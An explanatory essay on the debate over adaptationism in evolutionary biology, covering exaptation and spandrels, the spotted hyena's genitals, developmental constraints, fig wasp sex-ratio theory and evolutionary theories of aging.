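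Some of Gould and Vrba's colleagues preferred to define adaptation by present use because origins are hard to establish. Gould and Vrba answered that some origins can be tested against evidence, and that finding a small, running dinosaur with feathers that was ancestral to birds would settle the case of feathers. In 1996 paleontologists in China described *Sinosauropteryx*, a small running dinosaur covered in simple filaments, and discoveries of feathered dinosaurs that could not fly soon followed. These animals were relatives of the birds' ancestors and may not have been ancestors themselves, but they make it very likely that feathers came before flight.

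Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) objects that the new term ignores the history within every adaptation. A penguin's flipper is a modified wing, and the earliest known penguins already swam and did not fly, though they were less modified for swimming than later ones. Selection nearly always works on something that already exists, so a loose definition makes almost everything an exaptation.

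Gould and Vrba had partly anticipated this, since they expected complex organs to be mixtures of adaptations and exaptations. The African black heron, for instance, spreads its wings over shallow water to make shade in which it can see fish. They counted the posture as an adaptation for fishing and the wing as an exaptation for it. "Exaptation" is therefore useful only when a biologist says which feature and which use it refers to, and the same is true of "adaptation".

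### The spotted hyena

The genitals of female spotted hyenas are the case Gould returned to most confidently, and they are a good test of how well anyone can show that a trait is a spandrel. Females are larger than males and dominate them. A female's clitoris is as large as a male's penis and can become erect, and she mates and gives birth through it. Her labia are fused into what looks like a scrotum. When two clan members meet, they stand head to tail, lift a hind leg, and sniff each other's genitals for 10 to 15 seconds.

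Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, wrote in 1972 that he could think of no purpose for the female's organ other than this ceremony. He suggested that selection favored it because a conspicuous structure kept the animals together longer, which helped them restore their social bonds.

Gould and Vrba thought that he had inferred the organ's origin from its present use. The penis and the clitoris develop from the same tissue, and high levels of androgens (hormones such as testosterone) can make a clitoris grow to look like a penis. If selection favored large, dominant females, and androgens made them so, the unusual genitals might have followed automatically, and the hyenas could have started using them in greetings later. In 1979 Racey and Skinner had found that female spotted hyenas had as much androgen in their blood as males. In the two other hyena species they studied, females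 had much less androgen than males, did not dominate them, and had ordinary genitals.

These measurements link the hormones with the genitals and with dominance, but they do not show which of these selection favored. Gould and Vrba admitted that selection might instead have favored the genitals, with high androgen as the means and dominance as the by-product. They claimed only that Kruuk should have considered the alternative.

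Later writers were less careful. Gould's 1997 paper lists the hyena's genitals as an example of a spandrel, and Sterelny and Griffiths flatly describe its clitoris as a side effect of selection for aggression and the associated hormones. A plausible story became a textbook example before anyone had tested it properly, which is what Gould and Lewontin had accused adaptationists of allowing.

Experiments have since weakened the hormonal explanation. In *The Ontogeny of the Urogenital System of the Spotted Hyena* (2005), Cunha, Place and colleagues blocked the action of androgens before birth and concluded that the organ's overall size and shape do not depend on them in either sex. Androgens from the fetal testes did account for differences in internal structure between males and females. A 2014 review by Cunha, Risbridger and colleagues also concluded that the organ's early formation is independent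 of androgens, because it takes shape before the fetus's gonads can make any.

Androgens still have some effect. Drea, Place and colleagues reported in 2002 that blocking them before birth permanently changed the females' anatomy and made their first births easier, which are normally long and often kill the young. So the hormones modify the organ but do not seem to cause its large size.

Kruuk may still be wrong. The clitoris could be a by-product of something else, perhaps whatever early process forms the penis in males, or selection could have favored it for a reason nobody has thought of. If the greeting ceremony is the explanation, its benefits must have outweighed the loss of many firstborn young. But anyone who calls a trait a spandrel has to say which other trait produced it, and here the proposed link has largely failed.

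An essay in Boston Review similarly criticizes Gould for treating developmental and evolutionary explanations as rivals. Knowing how hormones build an organ does not tell us whether selection favored it. But a by-product explanation makes claims about both development and selection, so developmental evidence can count against it, as it did with the hyenas.

### The replies

Some of Gould and Lewontin's premises have held up better than others. Their objection to dividing organisms into traits remains useful as a warning about badly chosen traits, such as supposed traits that cannot change independently. The human chin is a common example, because it may be only what remained when the teeth and muscles of the jaw shrank. The biologist Ernst Mayr, in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), agreed that explaining organisms piece by piece can mislead, since selection acts on whole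 individuals. But biologists have to divide organisms somehow, and Parker did not need to explain a dung fly's wings to predict how long it would mate.

The objection to replacing failed adaptive stories with new ones is weaker. John Maynard Smith had already answered it in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978), which responded to earlier criticisms by Lewontin. He wrote that a test of an optimality model tests a particular hypothesis about the animal's options, its constraints, what it maximizes and how the trait is inherited, not the general claim that nature optimizes. When a prediction fails, the biologist learns that part of that hypothesis was wrong, and trying another is ordinary science.

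This is a good defense of the modelers, but if a failed model doesn't count against the general claim, a successful one can't support it by itself either. Testing the claim requires many models together. The defense also doesn't excuse replacing a failed explanation with one that has no independent evidence, as in the bluebird research. Trade-offs need independent evidence too. The great tits' lower weight in years with hawks is evidence of a trade-off, but a biologist who assumes a trade-off just to save a prediction is adding another explanation without evidence.

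Mayr defended the neglect of other explanations, up to a point. He argued that biologists should try adaptive explanations first and turn to chance only when those have failed, because nobody can prove that something happened by chance. He also thought that asking what a structure is for had been enormously productive. Asking why veins have valves, for instance, helped William Harvey discover the circulation of the blood.

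Mayr was right that the question is productive, but an inventive biologist who follows his order of inquiry may never run out of adaptive explanations, and so may never consider the others. His claim about chance is also no longer true in general. Geneticists can calculate what pattern of DNA differences chance alone would produce and compare it with the pattern they observe. *Splendor and misery of adaptation*, a 2016 paper about genomes, therefore reverses Mayr's order and makes evolution without selection the starting hypothesis.

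Repetitive DNA shows why the starting hypothesis matters. Some biologists had suggested that it exists because spare copies are free to change and become useful genes later. Gould and Vrba objected that a future benefit cannot cause a present trait, since selection acts only on present effects. Some of these sequences can copy themselves and move around the genome, and they may accumulate because they do the organism too little harm for selection to remove them. Some could still become useful later, which would make them exaptations. For a beak or a mating display, though, biologists can seldom make a comparable calculation of what chance would produce, so Mayr's order is easier to defend there.

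The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), attacked the cathedral example. Builders can fill the corners beneath a dome in several ways, and he suggested that the builders of St. Mark's chose smooth curved surfaces because these suited mosaics. If so, the spandrels are more like adaptations than by-products. Gould replied that the four roughly triangular spaces would exist whatever the builders put in them.

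Both seem to be right, but about different things. The arches and the dome determine the number of gaps and their rough outline, but not the surface that fills them. A biologist can make the same mistake by asking whether a hyena's clitoris is a spandrel without saying whether this means its size, its internal structure or the difficult births it causes.

Dennett's more important point was that biologists cannot do without adaptationist reasoning. To call the spaces by-products, one has to know that the arches are there to hold up the dome. Gould and Vrba's explanation of the hyena also depended on an adaptation, since they took high androgen levels to be one. This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes to replace every adaptive explanation with one based on by-products, though explanations based on chance do not presuppose an adaptation.

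The critique's premise that plausibility is not sufficient evidence for an adaptive explanation has survived best, and almost nobody argued against it. Queller (1995) mocked Gould and Lewontin's style by imitating it in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, but he admitted that biologists in the 1970s had rushed to publish adaptive hypotheses "sometimes without much of a bow towards the evidence". He compared this to a gold rush, in which prospectors stake their claims first and test the nuggets later. He complained that Gould and Lewontin had called untested hypotheses "stories", as if nobody could test them. By 1995, he thought, many of the hypotheses were proving correct.

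The critique is right about what evidence an adaptive explanation needs, but it does not show that most adaptive explanations are false. Gould and Lewontin also claimed that the constraints on an organism's form are often more interesting and important than selection, and biologists have disputed that claim much more.

### What changed in practice

*Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution*, a 2012 review, describes exaptation, constraints and spandrels as part of normal textbook biology. A letter in The New York Review of Books replying to Gould claims that non-adaptive explanations have been commonplace in evolutionary psychology since the spandrels paper, and that the most popular view there is that art, music and religion are spandrels.

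It is harder to say how much of this Gould and Lewontin caused. Darwin had distinguished a trait's use from its origin when he discussed skulls in 1859, and George Williams had insisted on the distinction in 1966. Queller noted that many papers citing Gould and Lewontin list the alternatives, explain why they do not apply, and settle on an adaptive explanation. He offered this as evidence that the alternatives had not been very fruitful. But a biologist who gives evidence against a by-product explanation has done more than Barash did. Queller acknowledged that biologists were paying more attention to non-adaptive explanations, and that Gould and Lewontin's paper might be part of the reason.

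Separating a trait's use from its origin can change what researchers look for. Elephants get less cancer than expected for such large, long-lived animals, and many researchers have concluded that selection gave them special defenses against it. Compton, Ågren and colleagues (2024), in *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, argue that selection may instead have favored better tissue upkeep in general, with less cancer as a by-product. They point out that many "cancer genes" got their name because researchers found them while studying cancer. BRCA2, known for its link to breast cancer, has relatives in plants and fungi, where it has a role in the cell divisions that precede sexual reproduction.

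Compton and colleagues also think that mutations in such genes would harm an embryo long before they could cause a tumor. This makes it unlikely that cancer explains why the genes first evolved, but it could still explain some later change to them, such as the extra copies of TP53 that elephants carry. The difference between the two explanations matters in practice, because if Compton and colleagues are right, treatments that keep aging tissues in good condition might also prevent cancer.

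*Why did the human brain size evolve?*, a 2025 paper, describes a mathematical model of human evolution in which large brains evolve as a by-product of direct selection for more mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. The paper also finds that a larger brain usually raises fitness early in the process and slightly lowers it late. The large human brain in the model is therefore a spandrel throughout, even though it is useful for much of its history. Whether real brains evolved this way depends on whether the model's assumptions hold. A biologist who measured only the early benefit in the model would wrongly conclude that selection for brain size had produced the large brain. The same inference would be just as risky for a useful habit that an AI system picked up in training.

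## Constraints as explanation and as excuse

Gould and Lewontin thought that constraints on an organism's form are often more important than selection. Optimality modelers usually mean something different by "constraint", and they often introduce a new one just after a prediction has failed. The new constraint is sometimes a real discovery about the animal and sometimes only an excuse for the model.

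### Two meanings of "constraint"

A developmental constraint is a limitation on how far a trait can vary, or a "bias on the production of variant phenotypes", that results from the way an organism develops. This standard definition comes from a 1985 paper by John Maynard Smith and eight colleagues, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A limitation prevents some variants from ever appearing, while a bias makes some appear more often than others, so selection has more chances to spread the more common ones.

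This definition leaves open whether the missing variants would have been better. In *Two Concepts of Constraint*, Amundson (1994) argued that biologists had confused two ideas. A constraint on adaptation keeps an organism from being as well adapted as it might be. For example, a bird may keep choosing a poor food over a rich one because it cannot see the difference between them. Given its eyesight, it may be feeding as well as it can.

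A constraint on form limits the shapes an organism can grow, whether or not another shape would be better. Amundson's example is the way leaves spiral up a stem. In one common pattern, a leaf stands directly above an earlier one after five leaves and three turns around the stem. In another, this takes eight leaves and five turns. These numbers belong to the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Patterns with other numbers are rare.

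Chauncey Wright, an early supporter of Darwin, proposed that Fibonacci leaf patterns are an adaptation that keeps leaves from shading one another. The higher patterns place each leaf about 137.5 degrees around the stem from the last, and at the exact angle they approach, no leaf would sit directly above another. D'Arcy Thompson later objected that the low patterns, in which leaves often overlap, are much more common. He also pointed out that infinitely many other angles would prevent overlap just as well.

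In 1977 G. J. Mitchison explained the Fibonacci patterns in leaf arrangement by how plants grow. He supposed that the growing tip and the youngest leaves give off a substance that stops new leaves from forming nearby, so each new leaf starts at the first place where its concentration is low enough. He showed that this rule produces Fibonacci patterns, as do many other rules that keep leaves apart.

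Leaf patterns affect how much light a plant catches. But K. J. Niklas found in computer simulations that a plant can make up for a poor pattern by spacing its leaves farther apart along the stem or by tilting them. He concluded that the pattern was not, strictly speaking, a developmental constraint. Amundson replied that Niklas had shown only that the pattern need not constrain adaptation. The plant still cannot grow its leaves in most other patterns.

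Biologists often struggle to tell whether a constraint on form makes organisms less fit. Four-limbed vertebrates have a single bone in the upper part of each limb, and their development probably rules out two. Nobody can measure whether two would work better, because no four-limbed vertebrate with two exists for comparison.

### Background or rival cause

Optimality modelers assume that constraints are only the background to an adaptive explanation. Constraints may instead be rival causes of the trait, and which view is right depends partly on what counts as a cause.

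On one view, a cause has to be part of a process or transfer energy, as a bat does when it hits a ball. A constraint that only rules something out does neither. If mammals never vary toward growing wings on their backs, nothing has acted on them to prevent it. On this view, selection explains the traits mammals do have, and a biologist who discovers a new constraint should build a new adaptive model that includes it.

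On the other view, a cause is anything that would have changed the outcome if it had been different. If plants spaced their new leaves by a very different mechanism, the leaves might form other patterns, so the mechanism plants use is one cause of the patterns they have. The philosopher Roger Sansom proposed testing such claims by comparing lineages that have a constraint with otherwise similar lineages that lack it. Biases fit this view especially well because they make some outcomes more likely, as many ordinary causes do.

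Biologists may not have to settle what causes are, because the right explanation depends on the question. Selection may explain why a plant tilts its leaves at a certain angle, if the leaf pattern is taken as given. The way stems grow better explains why so many plants have leaf patterns with five and eight but hardly any have patterns with four and seven.

Some explanations do compete, however. Donald Symons proposed in 1979 that women have orgasms because selection strongly favored orgasm in men, and the tissue responsible forms in all embryos before the sexes differ. The adaptive explanation is that selection favored female orgasm directly. Elisabeth Lloyd's later analysis supports Symons. If he is right, adding a constraint to the adaptive model would not make it correct, because selection for female orgasm would not be the reason the trait exists.

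The foraging theorists David Stephens and John Krebs argued that biologists need adaptive models even to discover constraints, because without a model of good design they would have no reason to suppose that anything was limiting the animal. Amundson replied that embryologists can infer constraints on form without such models, from how organisms develop. He described a thought experiment by Pere Alberch in which some animals breed for many generations with as little selection and as much mutation as possible. Their descendants should gradually fill the gaps between their kind and others if selection created those gaps, but most of the gaps should remain if development created them.

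Interpreting the result would not require knowing which forms were fittest. Such evidence is valuable when a model has failed, because a biologist could have found the constraint without knowing about the failure.

### Why a mother might lay few sons

Sex ratios are a good place to look for such evidence, because the number of sons a mother produces affects her fitness directly and the theory gives exact predictions.

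In most species, selection favors roughly equal investment in sons and daughters. Every animal has one father and one mother, so when males are scarce, the average son leaves more offspring than the average daughter, and mothers who produce more sons have more grandchildren. The reverse holds when females are scarce. This reasoning assumes that a mother's sons compete for mates against males from the whole population.

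In 1967 the British biologist William Hamilton worked out what happens when males compete for mates only with their neighbors. Suppose that n mothers lay their eggs in one patch, the offspring mate with one another there, and then only the daughters leave. Each mother's sons compete largely with each other, so an extra son adds little to her fitness. An extra daughter can lay eggs elsewhere, and she also gives her brothers another possible mate.

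To find the best balance, count a mother's daughters and add the females that her sons mate with. If she lays a share s of sons, every other mother lays a share r, and all of them lay the same number of eggs, her success per egg is

W = (1 − s) + s × [(1 − s) + (n − 1)(1 − r)] / [s + (n − 1)r]

The part after the multiplication sign is the number of females per male in the patch. The stable share is the one that no mother can improve on once all the others use it. Setting the slope of W to zero and then putting s equal to r gives

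s = (n − 1) / 2n

The predicted share of sons is therefore 25% for two mothers and 40% for five, and approaches 50% as the number of mothers grows. For a lone mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

Suppose two mothers lay 20 eggs each. If both lay ten sons and ten daughters, each mother's sons mate with ten females, and her daughters plus her sons' matings total 20. If one mother switches to five sons and 15 daughters, her sons get a third of the 25 matings and her total rises to about 23. If both lay five sons, each total is 30. A mother who then went back to ten sons would get about 27, and one who cut back to one son would get about 25.

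Biologists have tested this theory most often on the wasps that pollinate figs. One or a few mothers enter a fig and lay their eggs in the flowers inside. In many species the mothers die there, so researchers can count them later. Their offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters fly away. A mother can control the sex of each egg by fertilizing it to produce a daughter or leaving it unfertilized to produce a son.

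Brothers and sisters often mate in these figs. Because of how the wasps inherit their genes, this inbreeding makes mothers more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons, which lowers the predicted share of sons. The review *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (2022) corrects for this by multiplying the prediction by (1 + F)/(1 + 2F), where F measures inbreeding from 0 to 1. If F is 0.2, the predicted share falls from 25% to about 21% for two mothers and from 40% to about 34% for five.

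### What the wasps do

In 1985, the biologists Steven Frank and Edward Allen Herre extended Hamilton's theory to cases where the number of mothers varies from fig to fig. In *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II*, Frank (1985) found that mothers laid a smaller share of sons when inbreeding and competition between brothers were greater, which strongly supported the predicted direction. But the mothers consistently laid fewer sons than earlier models had predicted. Frank examined the models' unrealistic assumptions one by one and derived new predictions where he could.

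Later studies have found much the same. The 2022 review covers 36 data sets from 25 species. Of the 33 data sets that included figs with two mothers, only two showed a lower share of sons when the second mother was present. Still, 16 of 24 species produced too few sons when two mothers shared a fig, and 17 of 20 did when three shared one. On average the shortfall was 1.5 percentage points with two mothers and 4.3 with three.

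In *Selective Regime and Fig Wasp Sex Ratios*, Herre, Machado and West (2001) studied 15 species and reported "qualitative and often quantitative agreement" with the theory. Millstein summarizes the same chapter as showing that the exact values seldom agree. The two descriptions may differ mainly in how close a match they require. A more informative finding was that the wasps came closest to the predictions, and differed least from one another, in the situations their species met most often. One would expect this if selection has had few chances to correct mistakes in rare situations.

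Small errors also reduce these wasps' fitness very little. In an example from the 2022 review, two mothers lay 210 eggs each, and the best number of sons for each is 45. A mother who lays anywhere from 42 to 48 sons has at least 99.9% of the best possible fitness. By contrast, in a population where mothers lay equal numbers of sons and daughters, a mother alone in a fig would raise her fitness by 80% if she laid only 10% sons. Selection for laying few sons is therefore much stronger than selection for laying exactly the right number. Fig wasp populations are large enough for selection to act even on tiny differences if conditions stay the same, but the best number changes whenever the other mother lays more or fewer eggs.

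A good average fit can also be misleading. If half of the mothers produce 10% sons and the other half produce 40%, their average is the 25% that Hamilton's formula predicts for pairs of mothers, even though none of them produces the model's optimal ratio. Steven Orzack has made this criticism of many fig wasp studies.

In experiments published in 1990 and 1991, Orzack and colleagues compared individual females from different strains of another wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, which lays its eggs in fly pupae. The strains all came from one natural population, but under the same conditions they produced different shares of sons. Females of some strains produced a larger share when more mothers were present, while females of other strains did not change the share. Selection had evidently not spread a single best response through the population. Nobody has checked whether similar differences among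 fig wasp mothers are inherited.

### What a mother can know

Hamilton's formula gives the best share of sons for a given number of mothers, but a mother may not know how many others there are. In that case she should produce the share of sons that suits the average number, so limits on what she knows change the prediction.

Constraints can also be a convenient excuse. If researchers expected 40% sons from groups of five mothers but found 25%, they could say that a mother notices other mothers but cannot count them, so she treats every group as a pair. If they found 33% instead, they could say that mothers can count only to three. Each explanation fits its result perfectly because the researchers chose it for that purpose.

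Experiments can test more directly what a mother notices. In two species of fig wasp, researchers put mothers with other females that could not produce offspring. In one species they cut off the other females' egg-laying organs, and in the other they irradiated the females so that their eggs would not develop. The fertile mothers laid more sons than when alone. Kinoshita and colleagues also found that a mother responded to a second female who arrived within half an hour, but not to one who arrived four hours later.

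This limit leads to a new prediction. If mothers enter a fig several hours apart, the first should lay as few sons as she would alone, so the brood may contain fewer sons than Hamilton's formula predicts. Researchers could test this by recording when each mother arrives.

Sometimes the evidence goes against a proposed limit. *Optimal sex allocation in a fig wasp* (Greeff and Newman, 2010) compared a model in which a mother knows only how many eggs she lays with one in which she also knows how many the other mother lays. The model with more knowledge explained the data 36 times better. Mothers with large clutches still laid too few sons, so ignorance of the other clutch does not explain that error.

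A much simpler mechanism might also produce the predicted pattern. Many fig wasps lay most of their sons first. *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* reports that in five species, mothers killed after an hour of laying had produced 66–70% sons, compared with 14–21% over a lifetime. The paper concludes that the share of sons rises in crowded figs because mothers get in each other's way, not because they adjust their behavior.

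Suppose a fig has room for 200 eggs and each mother lays 20 sons before she starts on daughters. A lone mother will lay 10% sons, two who share the space equally will lay 20%, and three will lay 30%. With F at 0.2, the corrected formula predicts 21% for two mothers and 29% for three. The wasps would match the theory closely without knowing anything about each other.

With five mothers, the same mechanism would give 50% sons, well above the predicted 34%. Real broods become mostly male when one fig holds unnaturally many mothers. But interference cannot be the whole explanation in every species, because in about half of those studied, mothers also lay more sons when other mothers are present. Laying sons first could itself be an adaptation, or it could have evolved for some other reason and turned out to be useful in crowded figs.

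### When a revision is legitimate

Researchers discovered the sons-first habit by interrupting mothers as they laid, so they can use it to predict what will happen in other situations. *Historical constraints and heterospecific interference lead to maladaptive sex ratio changes* (Greeff, Mnguni and Warren, 2025) makes such a prediction for *Ceratosolen arabicus*, a wasp that shares its figs with two other species. Males of the other species do not compete to mate with *C. arabicus* females, so a mother who is the only *C. arabicus* in a fig needs just enough sons to mate with her own daughters, whether or not other species are present. But if she lays sons first and the other wasps then take up the space, she will lose mainly daughters and end up with too large a share of sons.

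To test this, the researchers put a female of one of the other species into a fig about half an hour before the *C. arabicus* mother. Mothers alone in a fig averaged about 241 offspring. Mothers who shared a fig with a female of either other species had fewer offspring because they had fewer daughters. The sample was small, at 20 broods, but knowing that mothers lay sons first let the researchers correctly predict a mistake that a model of well-adjusted mothers would not have predicted.

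Greeff and colleagues attribute the mistake to a historical constraint, arguing that the wasps rely on a crude mechanism that fails in realistic conditions. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence that selection could not have improved it. The situation is not rare, since about 30% of the figs with *C. arabicus* mothers also contained at least one of the other species, and one of those species has lived in this type of fig for at least 4.5 million years. A better mechanism may never have arisen by mutation, or it may have had disadvantages that nobody has measured. Greeff and colleagues acknowledge that working backward from a misfit cannot distinguish a constraint from a failure of selection to produce the best trait.

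A biologist who adds a constraint to a failed model needs evidence for it apart from the failure. The revised model should also predict something new that could turn out to be false. Suppose a bird eats the poorer of two foods, and a biologist proposes that it can't see the difference between them. If the only evidence is that the bird eats the poorer food, the proposal just redescribes the model's failure. If the bird also fails to tell the foods apart when trained to choose between them for a reward, the constraint has independent support. The biologist can then predict that the bird will switch to the richer food once the two look different enough.

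The same standard applies to Omohundro's AI drives. If an AI lacks a predicted drive, anyone who says something counteracted the drive needs evidence for this besides the drive's absence.

The 2022 review discusses 11 possible reasons why fig wasp mothers seem to lay too few sons. With that many, a researcher could excuse almost any shortfall, but some of the reasons have already led to useful measurements. Genetic tests showed that researchers had mistaken two species of pollinating wasp in some figs for one. They had therefore counted too many mothers per brood, and separating the species improved the model's fit to the data.

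Sons may also die more often before researchers can count them. In *Ceratosolen fusciceps*, about 23% of male larvae die, compared with less than 7% of females. If mothers laid 21% sons, only about 18% of the surviving adults would be male, and the mothers would seem to have laid too few sons. In *C. arabicus*, however, more females die than males, so correcting for deaths would make the shortfall larger. Researchers have to measure mortality in each species before using it to correct a prediction.

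### The charge that nobody can test these models

*Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*, a 1987 paper by Graham Pierce and John Ollason, argues among other things that the theory is untestable. If an animal does not behave as a model predicts, a modeler can change the constraints or the currency until the model fits, and go on believing that the animal is optimal.

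Maynard Smith's reply to Lewontin applies here too, since a failed prediction counts against a particular model and not against the general claim. But Amundson notes that Gould and Lewontin were complaining that biologists keep believing a trait is some kind of adaptation no matter how many explanations fail, not that individual adaptive explanations are untestable.

Requiring independent evidence for each revision partly answers this complaint, because a biologist who cannot find such evidence must either leave the misfit unexplained or consider that something other than selection produced the trait.

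Statistical methods can also discourage careless revisions. Greeff and colleagues scored their models with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data but penalizes it for each adjustable parameter. A constraint that adds a parameter must improve the fit enough to offset the penalty. This protects against fitting noise, but a biologist can still invent a constraint that fits the data well and has no other support.

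Hamilton's theory could have been refuted. A mother who knows nothing about the other mothers should produce the same proportion of sons however many mothers there are, and one who knows more should produce a larger proportion as their number grows. If the proportion had fallen as the number of mothers grew in most of the 33 data sets, limits on what mothers know would not have explained it.

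## Why selection lets bodies decay with age

Most evolutionary biologists explain aging with theories that predict bodies will decay even if an organism could, in principle, last indefinitely. These theories differ from the intuitive view that aging is a constraint, that bodies wear out as cars do and selection cannot prevent it.

### The trouble with wearing out

Senescence is the decline of survival and fertility with age. In a 1952 lecture reprinted in *The Uniqueness of the Individual*, the British biologist Peter Medawar measured it by the chance of dying within each year of life. If 100 men reach 89 and 80 of them reach 90, that chance is 20%. In humans, the chance of dying is lowest at about age 12 and then rises smoothly. Without senescence, it would be the same at every age. People would still die, but a man of 80 would be as likely to reach 81 as a boy of seven is to reach eight.

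Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, objected to comparing bodies with machines because a body, unlike a machine, constantly replaces its material. He found it remarkable that an animal can build a complex body and then fail at "the much simpler task of merely maintaining what is already formed". Human teeth do wear down like tools, but that doesn't explain why the body doesn't grow new ones.

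The German biologist August Weismann proposed in the nineteenth century that selection produced a mechanism for killing worn-out individuals, who would otherwise take the place of healthy ones. Medawar pointed out that this assumes the old are already worn out, which is what needs explaining. Williams added that decades of research had found no such mechanism. He also thought selection would normally oppose one, because a longer-lived individual will leave more offspring if all else is equal. Some biologists still argue that aging is an adaptation, but the 2021 paper *Predation has small, short-term, and in certain conditions random effects* describes the opposite view as mainstream.

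### Why later births count for less

Medawar asked his audience to imagine a laboratory with 1,000 test tubes, of which 10% break by accident each month. Someone replaces the broken ones, and old tubes are no more fragile than new ones. After some years the stock includes 100 tubes less than a month old, 90 between one and two months old, 81 between two and three months old, and so on. Old tubes are scarce only because they have had more chances to break.

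Suppose the tubes now replace themselves by reproducing, all at the same rate. Tubes more than two years old make up about 8% of the stock, so they produce about 8% of the young. A defect that shattered tubes at two years would therefore reduce a tube's expected offspring by only 8%, compared with 81% for a defect that shattered them at two months.

Medawar rejected the familiar idea that aging evolved because selection cannot act on animals too old to breed. He argued that animals stop breeding because they age, so this idea can't explain how aging began.

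In 1966 William Hamilton, who also worked out the sex ratio theory, made the argument exact. Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown (2019), in *Evolutionary Ecology of Senescence and a Reassessment of Williams’ ‘Extrinsic Mortality’ Hypothesis*, restate his result. The strength of selection against an added risk of death at age x is

S(x) = l(x+1)m(x+1)e^(−r(x+1)) + l(x+2)m(x+2)e^(−r(x+2)) + …

As in the formula for R₀, l is the chance of living to a given age and m is the number of offspring at that age. The growth rate of the population is r. In a growing population, offspring born later make up a smaller share of later generations, so the factor e^(−ry) reduces the weight of births at age y.

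The sum, which biologists call the force of selection, includes only the births still to come. Before an animal starts breeding, all its births lie ahead, so selection opposes death equally strongly at every age until then. Each breeding year removes a term from the sum, which reaches zero after the last birth.

Suppose a bird has an 80% chance of surviving each year, whatever its age, and produces the same number of young every year. The population is stable, so r is zero. The share of the bird's expected lifetime births that come at least x years after it starts breeding is 0.8^x. That share is 33% for five years, 11% for ten and about 1% for twenty.

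Even though this bird does not age, selection opposes a cause of death at age 20 only about a ninth as strongly as one at age 10.

### Three ways to end up with an aging body

Medawar's own theory, mutation accumulation, makes few further assumptions. Harmful mutations keep arising, and some do harm only late in life. A mutation that kills the bird at 20 lowers its fitness by about 1%, so selection removes the mutation slowly. One that kills the bird at 40 lowers its fitness by about one part in 7,500. In a population of a few hundred birds, chance would affect the spread of such a mutation more than selection would. *Senescence*, a later review, describes these late ages as lying in a "selection shadow".

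Williams thought that selection could actively favor genes that cause aging. His theory is called antagonistic pleiotropy, pleiotropy being the term for one gene's having several effects. He imagined a gene that helps bones harden in a young animal and later hardens its arteries. To find out whether such a gene would spread, he multiplied the size of each effect, m, by the proportion of lifetime reproduction that it touches, p, and combined the results:

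W = (1 + m₁p₁)(1 + m₂p₂)…

The gene spreads if W is greater than 1. (The m here is unrelated to the births in Hamilton's formula.)

Suppose a version of a gene raises the bird's births by 3% during its first five breeding years and kills it at 20. Those five years contain 67% of its expected lifetime births, so the version adds 3% of 67%, or about 2.0%, to the total. Death at 20 removes only about 1.2%, so the version spreads. If it killed the bird at 10, it would remove about 11%, and selection would eliminate it. The break-even age of death is between 17 and 18.

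Once every bird carries this gene, none lives past 20, so a new mutation that would kill at 21 does not reduce reproduction. Williams therefore expected senescence to reinforce itself. But he also expected selection to favor other genes that delayed or softened the harm, so the rate of aging would settle at a balance between these two effects.

In 1977 the British biologist Thomas Kirkwood described the trade-off in terms of energy. The soma is the whole body apart from the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. Kirkwood's disposable soma theory holds that energy used to repair the soma is not available for growth and reproduction. Suppose the bird could either repair itself perfectly forever, or use less energy on repair and decay after ten years. Perfect repair adds only the 11% of births that come after the tenth year. If it uses more than about 11% of the energy that would otherwise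 go into young, the bird that decays leaves more descendants.

| Theory | Why late harm persists | What an animal would lose early in life without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation accumulation | Selection is too weak to remove it | Nothing |
| Antagonistic pleiotropy | The same gene helps earlier in life | The gene's early benefit |
| Disposable soma | Saving on repair frees energy for breeding | Some of its early young |

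All three theories can be true of the same animal, and the disposable soma theory is largely a physiological explanation of why Williams's trade-off might exist. The long-lived laboratory worms that produce fewer early offspring and the long-lived yeast strains that grow slowly fit the last two theories better than the first.

### Flies that had to breed late

If bodies decay because later births count for little, making later births count for more should slow the decay. In 1984 the biologist Michael Rose published an experiment that did this with fruit flies. He bred five populations at two weeks of age. In five others, he started each generation only from older flies' eggs, raising the breeding age in steps to ten weeks. Flies in these populations that died or became infertile before that age left no descendants, so the force of selection stayed at its maximum for ten weeks instead of two.

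The late-breeding flies evolved longer lives in fewer than 20 generations, and they laid fewer eggs when young. Leo Luckinbill and colleagues published a similar experiment the same year, in which late-breeding lines also came to outlive early-breeding ones.

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between wild species. The researchers changed the age at which births counted toward the next generation in several populations at once, so chance is unlikely to explain why all of them responded in the same direction. The flies' longer lives also show that their original lifespan was not the longest their bodies could evolve to reach.

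Antagonistic pleiotropy and the disposable soma theory both predict the drop in early egg-laying. Mutation accumulation alone does not, but it could explain part of the difference in lifespan. In the flies that always bred at two weeks, mutations that did harm only after that age could build up because selection did not remove them. Some of the lifespan gap may therefore have arisen because these populations deteriorated rather than because the others improved.

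In 1994, however, Armand Leroi, Adam Chippindale and Rose reported that the long-lived flies laid fewer early eggs only under some test conditions. So the experiments support the idea that selection weakens with age better than they support any one account of what flies give up to live longer.

### Species that hardly seem to age

Medawar believed that wild animals almost never live long enough to become senile. Researchers have since observed senescence in many wild mammals, birds and insects, according to *Effects of Extrinsic Mortality on the Evolution of Aging*. These observations don't damage the theory. Williams had already objected that an animal can be declining long before it is senile, as athletic records show for men in their thirties. Hamilton's result also doesn't require old animals to be rare. Moorad and colleagues point out that the force of selection would fall with age even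 in a population where nobody died, because such a population would keep growing and late births would make up less and less of it.

A harder problem is that some species show little sign of aging. In 2014 Owen Jones and colleagues compared how death rates and fertility change with age in 46 species, including mammals, birds, reptiles, invertebrates, plants and an alga. According to *Aging is not a disease*, death rates rose with age in some species, stayed level in others and fell in several. Fertility varied just as much, increasing with age in some species. Modern humans had an unusually steep rise in death rates late in life.

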